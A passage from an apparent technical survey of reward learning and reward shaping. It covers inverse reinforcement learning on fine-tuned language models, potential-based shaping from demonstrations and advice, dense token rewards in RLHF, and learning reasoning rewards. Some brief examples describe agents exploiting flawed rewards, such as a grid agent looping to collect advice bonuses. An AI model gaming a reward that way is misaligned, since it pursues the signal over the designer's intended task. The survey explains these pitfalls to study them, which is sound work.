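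Apart from rounding, every total is 2.41 below the true reward, so the answers keep their order. The task's reward arrives only at the end, but the log-probabilities already distinguish a promising start from a poor one at the first token, so fine-tuning has turned a sparse reward into a dense one.

The recovered reward r may not measure quality. If an expert often opens with a stock phrase, the reward is higher for that phrase. The equation also doesn't show how to improve on the fine-tuned model. The maximum-entropy model includes a bonus for keeping choices random, and an agent that maximised log π plus this bonus would reproduce the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, the agent would favour the most probable answers, which are often short because adding a token never raises an answer's total log-probability.

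### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues get round the preference for short answers by subtracting the log-probabilities of an earlier version of the model, saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token's reward is then

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

which is positive if the second half of fine-tuning made the token more probable. The model writes new answers to the same prompts, and training adjusts the probability of each token according to the total reward from that token onwards. This training rule is a basic algorithm called REINFORCE, and the whole method is Dense-Path REINFORCE.

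They tested it on four base models with 100,000 prompts and answers from the Open-Orca dataset. For comparison, they trained SPIN and GSIL, which also learn from demonstrations and the model's own answers, and a version of their method that gives the same total reward only at the end. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

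| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Reward only at the end | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Without subtracting the halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% | 54.8% | 49.8% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 48.1% |

Dense-Path REINFORCE also had the highest win rate for every base model on two other sets of prompts. Rewarding each token made a large difference for Mistral and a smaller one for the other models. The log-probabilities alone did not improve on fine-tuning (last column). When the researchers instead estimated V and removed the shaping, win rates fell by about 2 to 9 points, which they attribute to noise in the estimates.

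Subtracting the halfway model does more than shape the reward. By the same equation, that model's log-probabilities also contain a reward, so the result is a shaped version of the difference between two rewards. Li and colleagues prove that training on the result still improves the true return if the error per token is small enough, but their guarantee is loose. At their limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a measured gain of about 20.

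Language models wrote many of the Open-Orca answers used as expert demonstrations, and another language model judged the results. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from such answers than it would through fine-tuning alone, but it does not show how well the method would work with a small set of answers by human specialists.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

A reward that contains shaping can mislead an agent when the environment changes, as in the corridor with reversed controls.

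Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to remove the shaping. Like Ho and Ermon, they train a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, but they give it a fixed form. The probability that an action came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action and f is a function that the classifier learns. When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability. An unrestricted f is therefore the same shaped reward that Li and colleagues later found in fine-tuned models.

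Fu and colleagues then split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g sees only the current state, and h takes up the shaping. After training, one keeps g as the reward and discards h. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the optimal value function plus a constant, under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The outcome of every action is certain.
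- The possible moves link all the states together, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

To see why the links matter, suppose that f has been learned exactly, so that g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) equals r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) for every possible step. Rearranging this equation shows that h(s′) − V*(s′) depends only on s, so the difference between h and V* must be the same at all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. If links connect every state, this difference is the same everywhere, and g differs from r only by a constant.

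The corridor shows what can happen otherwise. If every move changes the agent's cell, the links join even cells only to even cells and odd cells only to odd cells. Training could then return a reward that is 3 too high on even cells and 3 too low on odd ones. These errors cancel as the agent walks, but in a new corridor where it could stand still, it would earn −1 + 3 = 2 per step by staying on an even cell forever. A wall at the far end of the original corridor would prevent these errors, because an agent that bumps into it stays where it is, which links an even cell to an odd one.

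Text fails the third condition because each text can be reached in one step from only one shorter text. The split therefore cannot recover a unique reward from a language model's token probabilities. This matters little within a single answer, where adding a token always works the same way.

In one experiment, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left, then trained a new agent where it had to pass on the right. The new agent reached the goal consistently only when the learned reward depended on the state alone. In another experiment, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new agent trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316. With the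 policy from Ho and Ermon's method, transferred unchanged, the robot scored −59 and did not move forward.

The method therefore transferred part of the task, but restricting the reward to states lowered the score on a simulated running task from 1,840 to 892 when the environment stayed the same. The designer cannot tell from demonstrations in one environment whether the true reward depends only on the state, and so has to assume that it does. The constant left in g can also matter in tasks that end early, as it does when rewards are learned from comparisons.

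Marklund and Van Roy propose a similar separation for comparisons. They assume that people judge a segment by its total reward plus their own estimate of the reward that will follow, and their method fits the reward and the estimate as two functions. In the treasure example, the person's mistaken belief in a shortcut appears as a high estimate on the left of the grid, while the learned reward remains at the treasure. They prove that this works even if people judge by total reward alone. In computational tests, the method recovered the reward from the choices of a person with false beliefs about the environment.

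## Adding a learned reward to a task's own reward

When a task already has a correct reward, separating a learned reward from the shaping mixed into it matters less. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for putting a cup on a shelf, human approval or demonstrations only need to help it learn to do so faster, and the task's reward can in principle correct people's mistakes. Whether it does depends on where the learned signal enters training.

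### Combining approval with a task reward

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of using a trainer's approval to help an ordinary learner. The task was Mountain Car, in which the car gets −1 for each step until it reaches the top of the hill. The approval models Ĥ(s, a) came from two earlier TAMER sessions, one typical of the sessions by 19 trainers and the other the best of them. The ordinary learner was SARSA(λ), which resembles Q-learning but estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its exploratory moves. Each combination ran at least 30 times, for 500 episodes per run.

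| Use of the approval model | Does its weight fade? | Total reward compared with the ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the Q-values only when choosing an action | Yes | Highest of all |
| Let the TAMER agent choose some of the actions | Yes | Higher |
| Add it to the reward | Yes | Higher |
| Add it to the Q-values when choosing and when updating | No | Higher |
| Start the Q-values from it | – | Not consistently higher |
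| Use its highest value in each state as a potential | No | Little change |
| Offer the TAMER agent's choice as an extra action | – | Higher with the best trainer's model, much lower with the typical one |
| Give it to the learner as an extra input | – | Lower |

Where the weight fades, it shrinks by 2% after every episode, leaving 13% after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. Approval added to the reward is not potential-based, so it could change which policy is best, but fading removes this risk. Most of the combinations that outperformed the ordinary learner after 500 episodes were also better than that learner was after 1,000.

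The potential had little effect, and Knox and Stone infer that approval ranks the actions available in a state but carries little information about which states are better. This fits the later finding that people tend to judge behaviour by something like its advantage. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of zero, so a potential built from the highest advantage in each state would be zero everywhere and give the agent no guidance.

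Performance also depended on the initial Q-values. On its own, the learner did best when they all started at 0, which is optimistic because every return in this task is negative. The combinations mostly did better when they started at −120, roughly the return of a good policy. Estimates that start at 0 can only fall. If the trainer's model steers the car towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fall first, while untried bad actions stay at 0 and look better.

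### Guiding choices or changing the reward

When approval is added to the reward, it becomes part of what the learner predicts. In Mountain Car, if the weighted approval averaged more than 1 per step, it would outweigh the step penalty, and the car would earn more by staying off the hilltop while the weight lasted. Approval cannot build up like this if it is used only to choose actions. It still guides the car toward the actions the trainer would have chosen, but the learner learns the value of those actions from the task's reward alone.

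Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful methods and added a second task, in which the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also tried a range of weights for each method, since the earlier comparison had reported only the best one. The two methods that affect only the choice of action beat both the ordinary learner and the approval model on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Adding approval to the reward made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at its best weight. The method that uses approval both to choose actions and to update values came in between. They conclude that a method works better the more directly it affects the agent's choices, and worse the more it interferes with the value updates. Two small tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning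 behind it does not depend on either task.

They then let the trainer step in at any point during learning. The program records where in the task the trainer has recently given feedback, and gives approval more weight in similar situations and less elsewhere. Each condition had only three runs, with one of the researchers as trainer. Even in the least clear-cut condition, the agent collected almost twice the ordinary learner's reward.

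### Potentials from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential directly from recordings. A state-action pair gets a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d)).

The maximum runs over the recorded states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a, and Φ is zero if there are none. The matrix Σ sets how far a recorded state's influence reaches. In the pole-balancing task, with every state variable scaled between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to exp(−d²/0.4), where d is the distance to the nearest recorded state with that action. The potential is 1 at the recorded state, 0.54 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.08 at a distance of 1.

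The demonstrator for pole balancing was a near-optimal trained agent that made 5% of its moves at random. Brys and colleagues varied the length of the recording from 1 to 4,096 steps. They compared the potential with HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), which fits a decision tree to the recording and uses the tree's choices to initialize the Q-values. A recording of 128 steps was too short to produce a useful tree, but with the potential the agent learned much faster than it did unaided. It also reached near-optimal policies with recordings orders of magnitude shorter than the tree needed. With the longest recordings, HAT did better because the tree averages out the random moves, whereas the potential is raised around every one of them.

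In a version of the video game Super Mario, the agent received a recording of one run by one of four demonstrators, whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. One demonstrator was a human who averaged 1,924 points but played inconsistently, and a decision tree learned least from that recording. The agent with the potential did at least as well as the alternatives in every case. This is good evidence that a poor demonstration can help, but weaker evidence for shaping, because in this game Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the initial Q-values, which they had found worked better than also shaping the reward.

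With a potential that depends on the action, the shaping rewards still telescope, but they leave −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The agent therefore learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which counts against the demonstrated actions. To recover the best policy, it has to add Φ back whenever it picks an action, a step that an ordinary potential does not need. Knox and Stone's method does this by adding approval both when choosing and when updating, which explains why it could work without fading. Brys and colleagues do not mention the step for pole balancing, where they did shape the reward.

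Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, use a potential that depends on both state and action. They compute it with a neural network trained on the demonstrations, for example one that estimates how probable a state-action pair is in the recordings. The method handles around 30 variables, and they tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm. The guarantee then depends on the agent estimating its shaped Q-values well and finding the action with the highest corrected value, which is harder when actions are continuous movements than when they come from a short list.

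### Potentials from an inferred reward

A potential that stores each recorded step also stores any disagreement between demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) therefore first uses IRL to summarise the demonstrations as a reward R_IRL(s), a weighted sum of state features. It then uses this reward for shaping in two ways. In the static version, R_IRL is the potential, so the agent is rewarded for moving to a state with a higher inferred reward. In the dynamic version, the agent learns a potential during training so that the shaping reward comes to equal R_IRL.

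They tested both in a maze, where each step carries a penalty of 1 and bumping into a wall a penalty of 10, and in the Mario game with 27 state variables. Each task had ten human demonstrations. The table also includes results for the potential of Brys and colleagues and for HAT.

| Agent | Maze, first episode | Maze, last episode | Maze, total over 150 episodes | Mario, first episode | Mario, last episode | Mario, total over 20,000 episodes |
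|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | −223 | −151,526 | −425 | 1,410 | 20.1 million |
| Static IRL potential | −7,973 | −166 | −93,592 | −44 | 1,432 | 22.3 million |
| Dynamic IRL potential | −3,494 | −268 | −113,689 | −391 | 1,399 | 25.7 million |
| Potential of Brys and colleagues | −324 | −186 | −159,635 | 130 | 1,268 | 22.3 million |
| HAT | −165 | −222 | −150,141 | −457 | 867 | 13.3 million |

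In the maze, the static version overtook the human demonstrator after 90 episodes, compared with 110 for the unaided learner and 115 for the dynamic version. In Mario, the dynamic version took 4,000 episodes to do so, the static version 10,000 and the unaided learner 11,000. Neither version ended significantly above the unaided learner in either task, so any benefit from the demonstrations was in learning speed. Longer demonstrations increased that benefit. When Suay and colleagues cut the Mario demonstrations from 953 observations to 500 or 100, the dynamic version's total reward fell, but its final score did not change significantly.

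The static version had by far the worst first episode in the maze, losing more than twice as much as the unaided learner. An episode stops after 6,000 steps, so step penalties alone cannot explain a score of −7,973. The agent must have hit walls at least about 200 times on average, possibly because a weighted sum of simple position features slopes steadily in one direction, and a slope towards the goal can lead straight into a wall. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would follow the path around the wall. An inferred reward scores each state on its own, and the method does not turn that score into a value.

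### Turning any advice into a potential

The dynamic version relies on a construction from *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015). They wanted designers to be able to state advice as a plain reward, such as +1 for moving right, and still have the guarantee that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal.

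Using expert advice directly as the potential does not work. Suppose an expert sets the potential Φ(s, a) to 1 for an action worth encouraging and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, an agent that takes this action and then does something else receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which punishes it for following the advice. In one pole-balancing test, an agent shaped this way kept the pole up for 80 steps by the end of training, while an agent with no advice managed 5,115. Raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the advised agent's result to 8,618 steps.

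Harutyunyan and colleagues worked backwards from the reward they wanted. If the advice is R†(s, a), the potential should satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a),

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

This is the equation for a Q-value with −R† as the reward, so the agent can learn Φ with its usual algorithm while it learns the task. Once learned, Φ(s, a) is the negative of the total advice the agent expects to collect from that point on, and the shaping reward equals R† on average.

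On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice was a bonus of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this bonus directly got worse over time because it found a loop. When the same advice was converted into a potential, the agent learned faster than it did without advice. In pole balancing, the converted advice led to 9,982 steps out of a possible 10,000, compared with 9,511 for advice added directly.

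However, the claim that this shaping preserves the best policy seems hard to reconcile with the 1999 theorem. If the shaping reward ends up equal to whatever the expert suggested, bad advice should harm the agent as much as it would if the designer had added it directly to the reward.

### The leftover term

Behboudian and colleagues found the error. Harutyunyan and colleagues had calculated that the telescoping sum leaves −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. They set Φ₀ to zero everywhere, and then there seemed to be nothing to add back. But that calculation holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an agent choosing at time t, the shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φ_t(s, a), so its shaped Q-value is

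Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

This leftover term depends on the action and uses the current potential, which is no longer zero. Since Φ_t is minus the expected advice, subtracting it adds the advice in. The agent picks the action with the highest total of task reward and advice, so bad advice can change its choice.

Their counterexample is a grid of four cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.3, and a bad expert gives +1 for every move away from the goal. From a cell beside the goal, entering the goal earns 1. Stepping away and back indefinitely earns 1 in advice on every other step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. In the experiment, the agent with converted advice did not settle on the best policy, and more exploration did not help. Harutyunyan and colleagues had not seen this problem because they had tested only helpful advice.

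Behboudian and colleagues tried to repair this by adding the current Φ_t back when the agent chooses an action. The agent then found the goal despite the bad expert, but with a good expert it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute the slower learning to changes in Φ during training. Positive advice makes Φ more negative over time, but the agent collected its shaping rewards under older values of Φ, which were closer to zero. Adding the latest, more negative value therefore overcorrects and discourages the moves that the expert recommended.

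The dynamic IRL potential has the same flaw. Suay and colleagues wrote that the agent could still learn the task with suboptimal demonstrations, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy. That argument applies to their static version, provided terminal states have zero potential. It does not apply to the dynamic version, where the inferred reward acts as if it were added directly to the task reward once the potential has converged, so a badly inferred reward could change the best policy. This does not affect their measurements, in which the dynamic agents' final scores were not significantly different from the unaided learner's.

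### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, and learns Φ separately from the advice as before. It then picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, with whatever guarantee of finding the best policy an ordinary learner has. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which reviews this line of work, accordingly credits PIES with policy invariance by the end of training.

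PIES closely resembles the best of Knox and Stone's methods, but their agent adds only the approval predicted for the next action, while a PIES agent adds the total advice it expects to collect from that action onward. It can therefore follow advice whose benefit comes only several steps later. In the four-cell grid, the PIES agent found the goal with the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. On the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, good advice clearly sped up its learning.

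A weakness of fading is that the designer has to choose its speed. In the four-cell grid, Behboudian and colleagues let bad advice fade over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, because those settings worked best. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess the speed or run trials, which use up some of the experience the advice was meant to save. Wu and colleagues cite this extra setting as a reason to use a fixed potential with the correction instead of a fading schedule.

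### Potentials that change during training

Learned potentials often improve during training, and recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee still holds when they do. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a potential that comes from an AI model and keeps changing, and relies on the guarantee still holding. Bahrpeyma treats this as a question that classical theory does not fully answer. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a potential that predicts how much text a language model has left to write. They warn that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if designers update the potential along with the policy, and recommend freezing the potential first.

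The first of these positions goes back to Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, who noted that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential and extended the result to

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The sum telescopes as before, because each state's potential enters once with a plus on arrival and once with a minus on departure, and both entries use the value from the moment of arrival. For an agent in state s at time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, t). That is the same for every action, so the ranking of policies does not change. Nothing in the argument restricts how the potential changes, and it may even respond to what the agent does.

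When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential the state had when the agent arrived. Suppose the potential is 5 on arrival and an update raises it to 7 before the agent leaves. If the program subtracts 7, the agent loses 2 that it would not have lost on another route. The potential must also be zero at terminal states, as with a fixed potential, and depend only on the state and the time. Harutyunyan and colleagues' construction does not meet this last condition. A potential can safely change over time, or depend on the action if the agent adds it back. If it does both, the agent must add back the current values, which is the repair that made learning slow.

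Zhang and colleagues' warning is still sound as advice about learning. The shaped Q-values equal Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t), so they change whenever the potential changes, and the agent's estimates lag behind. For example, an agent might choose between two actions whose true values are 5 and 4. It last updated its estimate for the worse action when the state's potential was 0, so that estimate is 4. If the potential then rises to 3 and the agent tries the better action, the estimate for the better action becomes 2. The agent will then prefer the worse action until it tries that action again. Such errors fade if the potential settles and the agent keeps exploring, but they may persist if the potential keeps changing. An agent that learns from stored experience can reduce the problem by recalculating all its stored shaping rewards with the latest potential, so that they are at least consistent with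 one another.

Some changes to the potential are harmless because they depend only on the time step. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) shapes an agent's reward with a single demonstration that records only states and may be far from optimal. The potential is minus the distance between the agent and the state that the demonstrator reached at the next time step, so it changes at every step. But the agent also observes the time and the demonstrator's state, which makes the potential a fixed function over a larger set of states. In grid worlds of up to 30 by 30 cells, the agent learned faster than an unaided one and still found the best route when the demonstration did not fully solve the task.

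### A safe potential can still be a bad one

Policy invariance does not limit how long a misleading potential can delay learning. For an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, a potential of 100 on a worthless state acts like an initial estimate of 100 for every action there. If an action ends the episode without reward, and each try closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value, the agent needs 44 tries to bring the estimate below 1. With 1,000 such states and four actions in each, it could need 176,000 tries. It would need more if the actions led from one overrated state to another, because it would then update each estimate towards other inflated estimates.

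Scaling up the potential increases both the benefit of good hints and the harm from bad ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale to use. Suay and colleagues multiplied their shaping rewards by 100 in the maze and by 1 in Mario. Brys and colleagues say that, for each task, a designer has to tune the scale of the potential and how far each recorded state's influence extends.

How much a poor start matters also depends on where the agent is learning. In the simulated maze, the agent using the static IRL potential made up for its poor start and collected the highest total reward of any method. A physical robot trained the same way would have started with about 200 collisions.

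## Training language models on learned rewards, sparse or dense

When a language model is trained with RLHF, there is usually no task reward to correct the learned one. The learned reward is also sparse, because the model gets a single score for an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long.

Many recent methods train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, every token in the first two gets +1 and every token in the others gets −1. A mistaken step in a correct solution therefore becomes more probable too. Training can discourage such steps only over many answers, because they are more common in bad solutions.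 *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) adds that when designers combine several rewards, credit from some can outweigh another's penalty for a mistake.

### Spreading the score over the words

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divided an answer's score among its tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token when computing the score. They averaged the weights in the last layer and rescaled them to add up to 1 over the answer. If an answer scores 2 and a token has a weight of 0.3, the token gets 0.6. This needs almost no extra computation, and they report faster and more stable training.

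They also argue that the method is potential-based, with a potential equal to the answer's score times the attention weights so far. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires a fixed potential that depends only on the current state. Here the state is the text so far, but the score and the weights depend on the finished answer, so the same opening can have different potentials in different answers.

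The shares add up to the original score, so they keep the ranking of whole answers. But an algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that point on can still learn to prefer a worse answer. Suppose an opening can continue in two ways. One leads to a score of 2, with 90% of the attention on the opening, and the other to a score of 1, with 20% on the opening. If the shares replace the end score, as in one variant that Chan and colleagues tested, the rewards left after the opening are 0.2 and 0.8, so training favours the lower-scoring answer.

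*RED* (2024) avoids this problem by running the reward model on unfinished text. Each token's reward is the change in score when it is added. Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.2, and the score becomes 0.9, 0.5 and finally 1.4 as the language model adds three tokens. The tokens earn +0.7, −0.4 and +0.9, which add up to the final score minus 0.2. These rewards are the same as the end score plus a shaping term whose potential is the score of the unfinished text, and zero for a finished answer. The reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for fragments may be poor, but with potential-based shaping they can only slow learning, not change which answer is best.

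*SCAR* (2025) points out another limitation of attention weights. They are never negative, so a phrase that spoils a good answer still earns credit. SCAR instead uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each piece of text with the average change in score when it is added to different combinations of the other pieces. This change can be negative. SCAR reached higher reward-model scores than attention weights, although a higher score need not mean a better answer.

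In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a noisy score among single tokens can amplify the noise, because people judge claims and sentences. They replace each sentence with alternatives, measure how the score changes, and use the changes to set the sentence's share of the score. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. They report steadier training and competitive quality. However, all the shares have the same sign, so a bad sentence in a well-scored answer still gets credit.

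Other 2026 methods change the advantages directly. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. For each token in a step, they estimate how much the step's score would change if a blank token replaced it. They then add the step's full score and a bonus proportional to the token's influence to the advantage from checking the final answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 48.0% with the answer check alone, 50.6% with the step scores added and 53.8% with the bonus as well. With the weakest of three process reward models, it was only 50.0%.

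*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* describes a method for distributing each reward's advantage across the tokens of a model's answer. The method compares the model's predictions for that answer with and without information about what the reward checks, and gives most of the advantage to the tokens whose predictions change most. In a database query, for example, the penalty for a wrong result falls mainly on the selected columns.

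| Method | Credit for a token | Potential-based? |
|---|---|---|
| *RED* | Change in the score from adding the token | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Share of the reward model's attention | No, the shares depend on the finished answer |
| *SCAR* | Average effect of the text on the score | No, for the same reason |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of its sentence's share | No, for the same reason |
| Wu, Tan and colleagues | Score of its step plus a bonus for influence | No, the extra credit does not cancel |
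| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | More of each reward's advantage where it is relevant | No, potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged |

A claim of policy invariance needs checking even when a paper uses the right formula. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a learned term to the reward model's score and trains it to resemble a sum of potential differences over tokens. But that sum leaves the potential of the finished answer, which differs between answers. Any score for whole answers can take this form if the potential is zero for all unfinished text, so the constraint rules nothing out. Chu also trains the term to rank preferred answers above rejected ones, which makes it a second reward model. With this term, GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The gain may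 come from a better objective rather than from learning the same one faster.

### A reward learned from worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar learn a reward from demonstrations in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they first posted in October 2025. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier and a language model in turn, as Ho and Ermon did. To keep the classifier from relying on the expert's style, R-AIRL sorts the examples differently:

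- Positive examples are the expert's solutions and those of the model's own solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- Negative examples are the model's solutions that reach a different answer, and expert solutions with errors put in on purpose.

For arithmetic, a program introduces the errors by flipping a sign, changing a number or swapping the final answer with an earlier one. For other subjects, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

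The classifier estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a positive example, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth, and the dense version scores all of them. A token without its own score gets the score of the next scored token. R-AIRL then averages the scores over the solution, compares the average with those of other solutions to the same problem, and gives every token the same advantage. So even in the dense version, the language model's training signal does not distinguish the words that were at fault from the rest. Density affects only what the classifier learns and which scores are averaged.

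Fanconi and colleagues tested three language models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). People wrote the arithmetic demonstrations, and language models wrote the others. The last column shows accuracy after training on a reward for correct final answers.

| Test | Language model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Reward for correct answers |
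|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
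| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% |

The best version beats SFT in seven of the nine rows, but picking it after seeing the results biases the comparison in the method's favor. The gains are large on arithmetic and about two points on the medical questions, which is within the margin of error.

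Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's failures to the classifier's mistakes, which token-level training amplifies. A likely source of these mistakes is that every token in a wrong solution counts as a negative example, even if the solution starts with the same lines as a correct one. At the last token, the classifier can use the whole solution.

### Does it work without a verifier?

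R-AIRL compares the model's final answers with the expert's. Where the expert is right, this is the same test that an external verifier, which checks whether answers are correct, would apply. Fanconi and colleagues' claim that R-AIRL needs no such verifier is therefore true only in a narrow sense. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the comparison raised accuracy from 31% to 56%, while the deliberate errors added at most two points. The researchers also used correct answers to held-out problems to decide which checkpoint of each model to keep.

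Anyone who has the expert's final answers can directly reward a model for matching them, and the reward for correct answers did better than R-AIRL in all nine rows. Matching answers would not work for an essay or a treatment plan, which has no short final answer.

Unlike a check on the final answer, the learned reward can rank solutions to new problems with no known answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions was more accurate than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. However, choosing the most common answer among the 16 is a strong alternative. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with at most 11.3 for the learned reward alone and 16.4 for a vote weighted by the reward. The learned reward can also help locate errors. When the researchers put one mistake into a correct arithmetic solution, the dense reward fell most sharply within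 seven tokens of it 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

### Training the writer and the critic together

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model as both writer and critic, without a built-in comparison of final answers. The critic reads an expert's answer and one of the model's own, reasons about them, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the writer gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. A tie gives each a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If the critic gets 0.55 for a tie, it does best to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

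Their tests included Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a set of harder mathematics problems) and poetry. The poetry figures measure how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task | Model size | SFT | Best other method without a verifier | Joint training | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
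| DeepMath | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

In mathematics, the critic receives the expert's answer and can learn to compare the results, which would in effect make it a verifier. Poetry is the better test of learning from demonstrations alone because poems have no result to compare, although a language model judged the poems. As with R-AIRL, the researchers chose checkpoints by their performance on held-out questions, which in mathematics requires a verifier.

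*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses a simpler method, without a critic. It rewards an answer for being similar in meaning to the human answer, as measured by an existing text-comparison model. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after training with the similarity reward alone, and 30.7% after SFT followed by the similarity reward. A good answer would score poorly if it took a different approach from the human one.

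### Scaling the reward by difficulty

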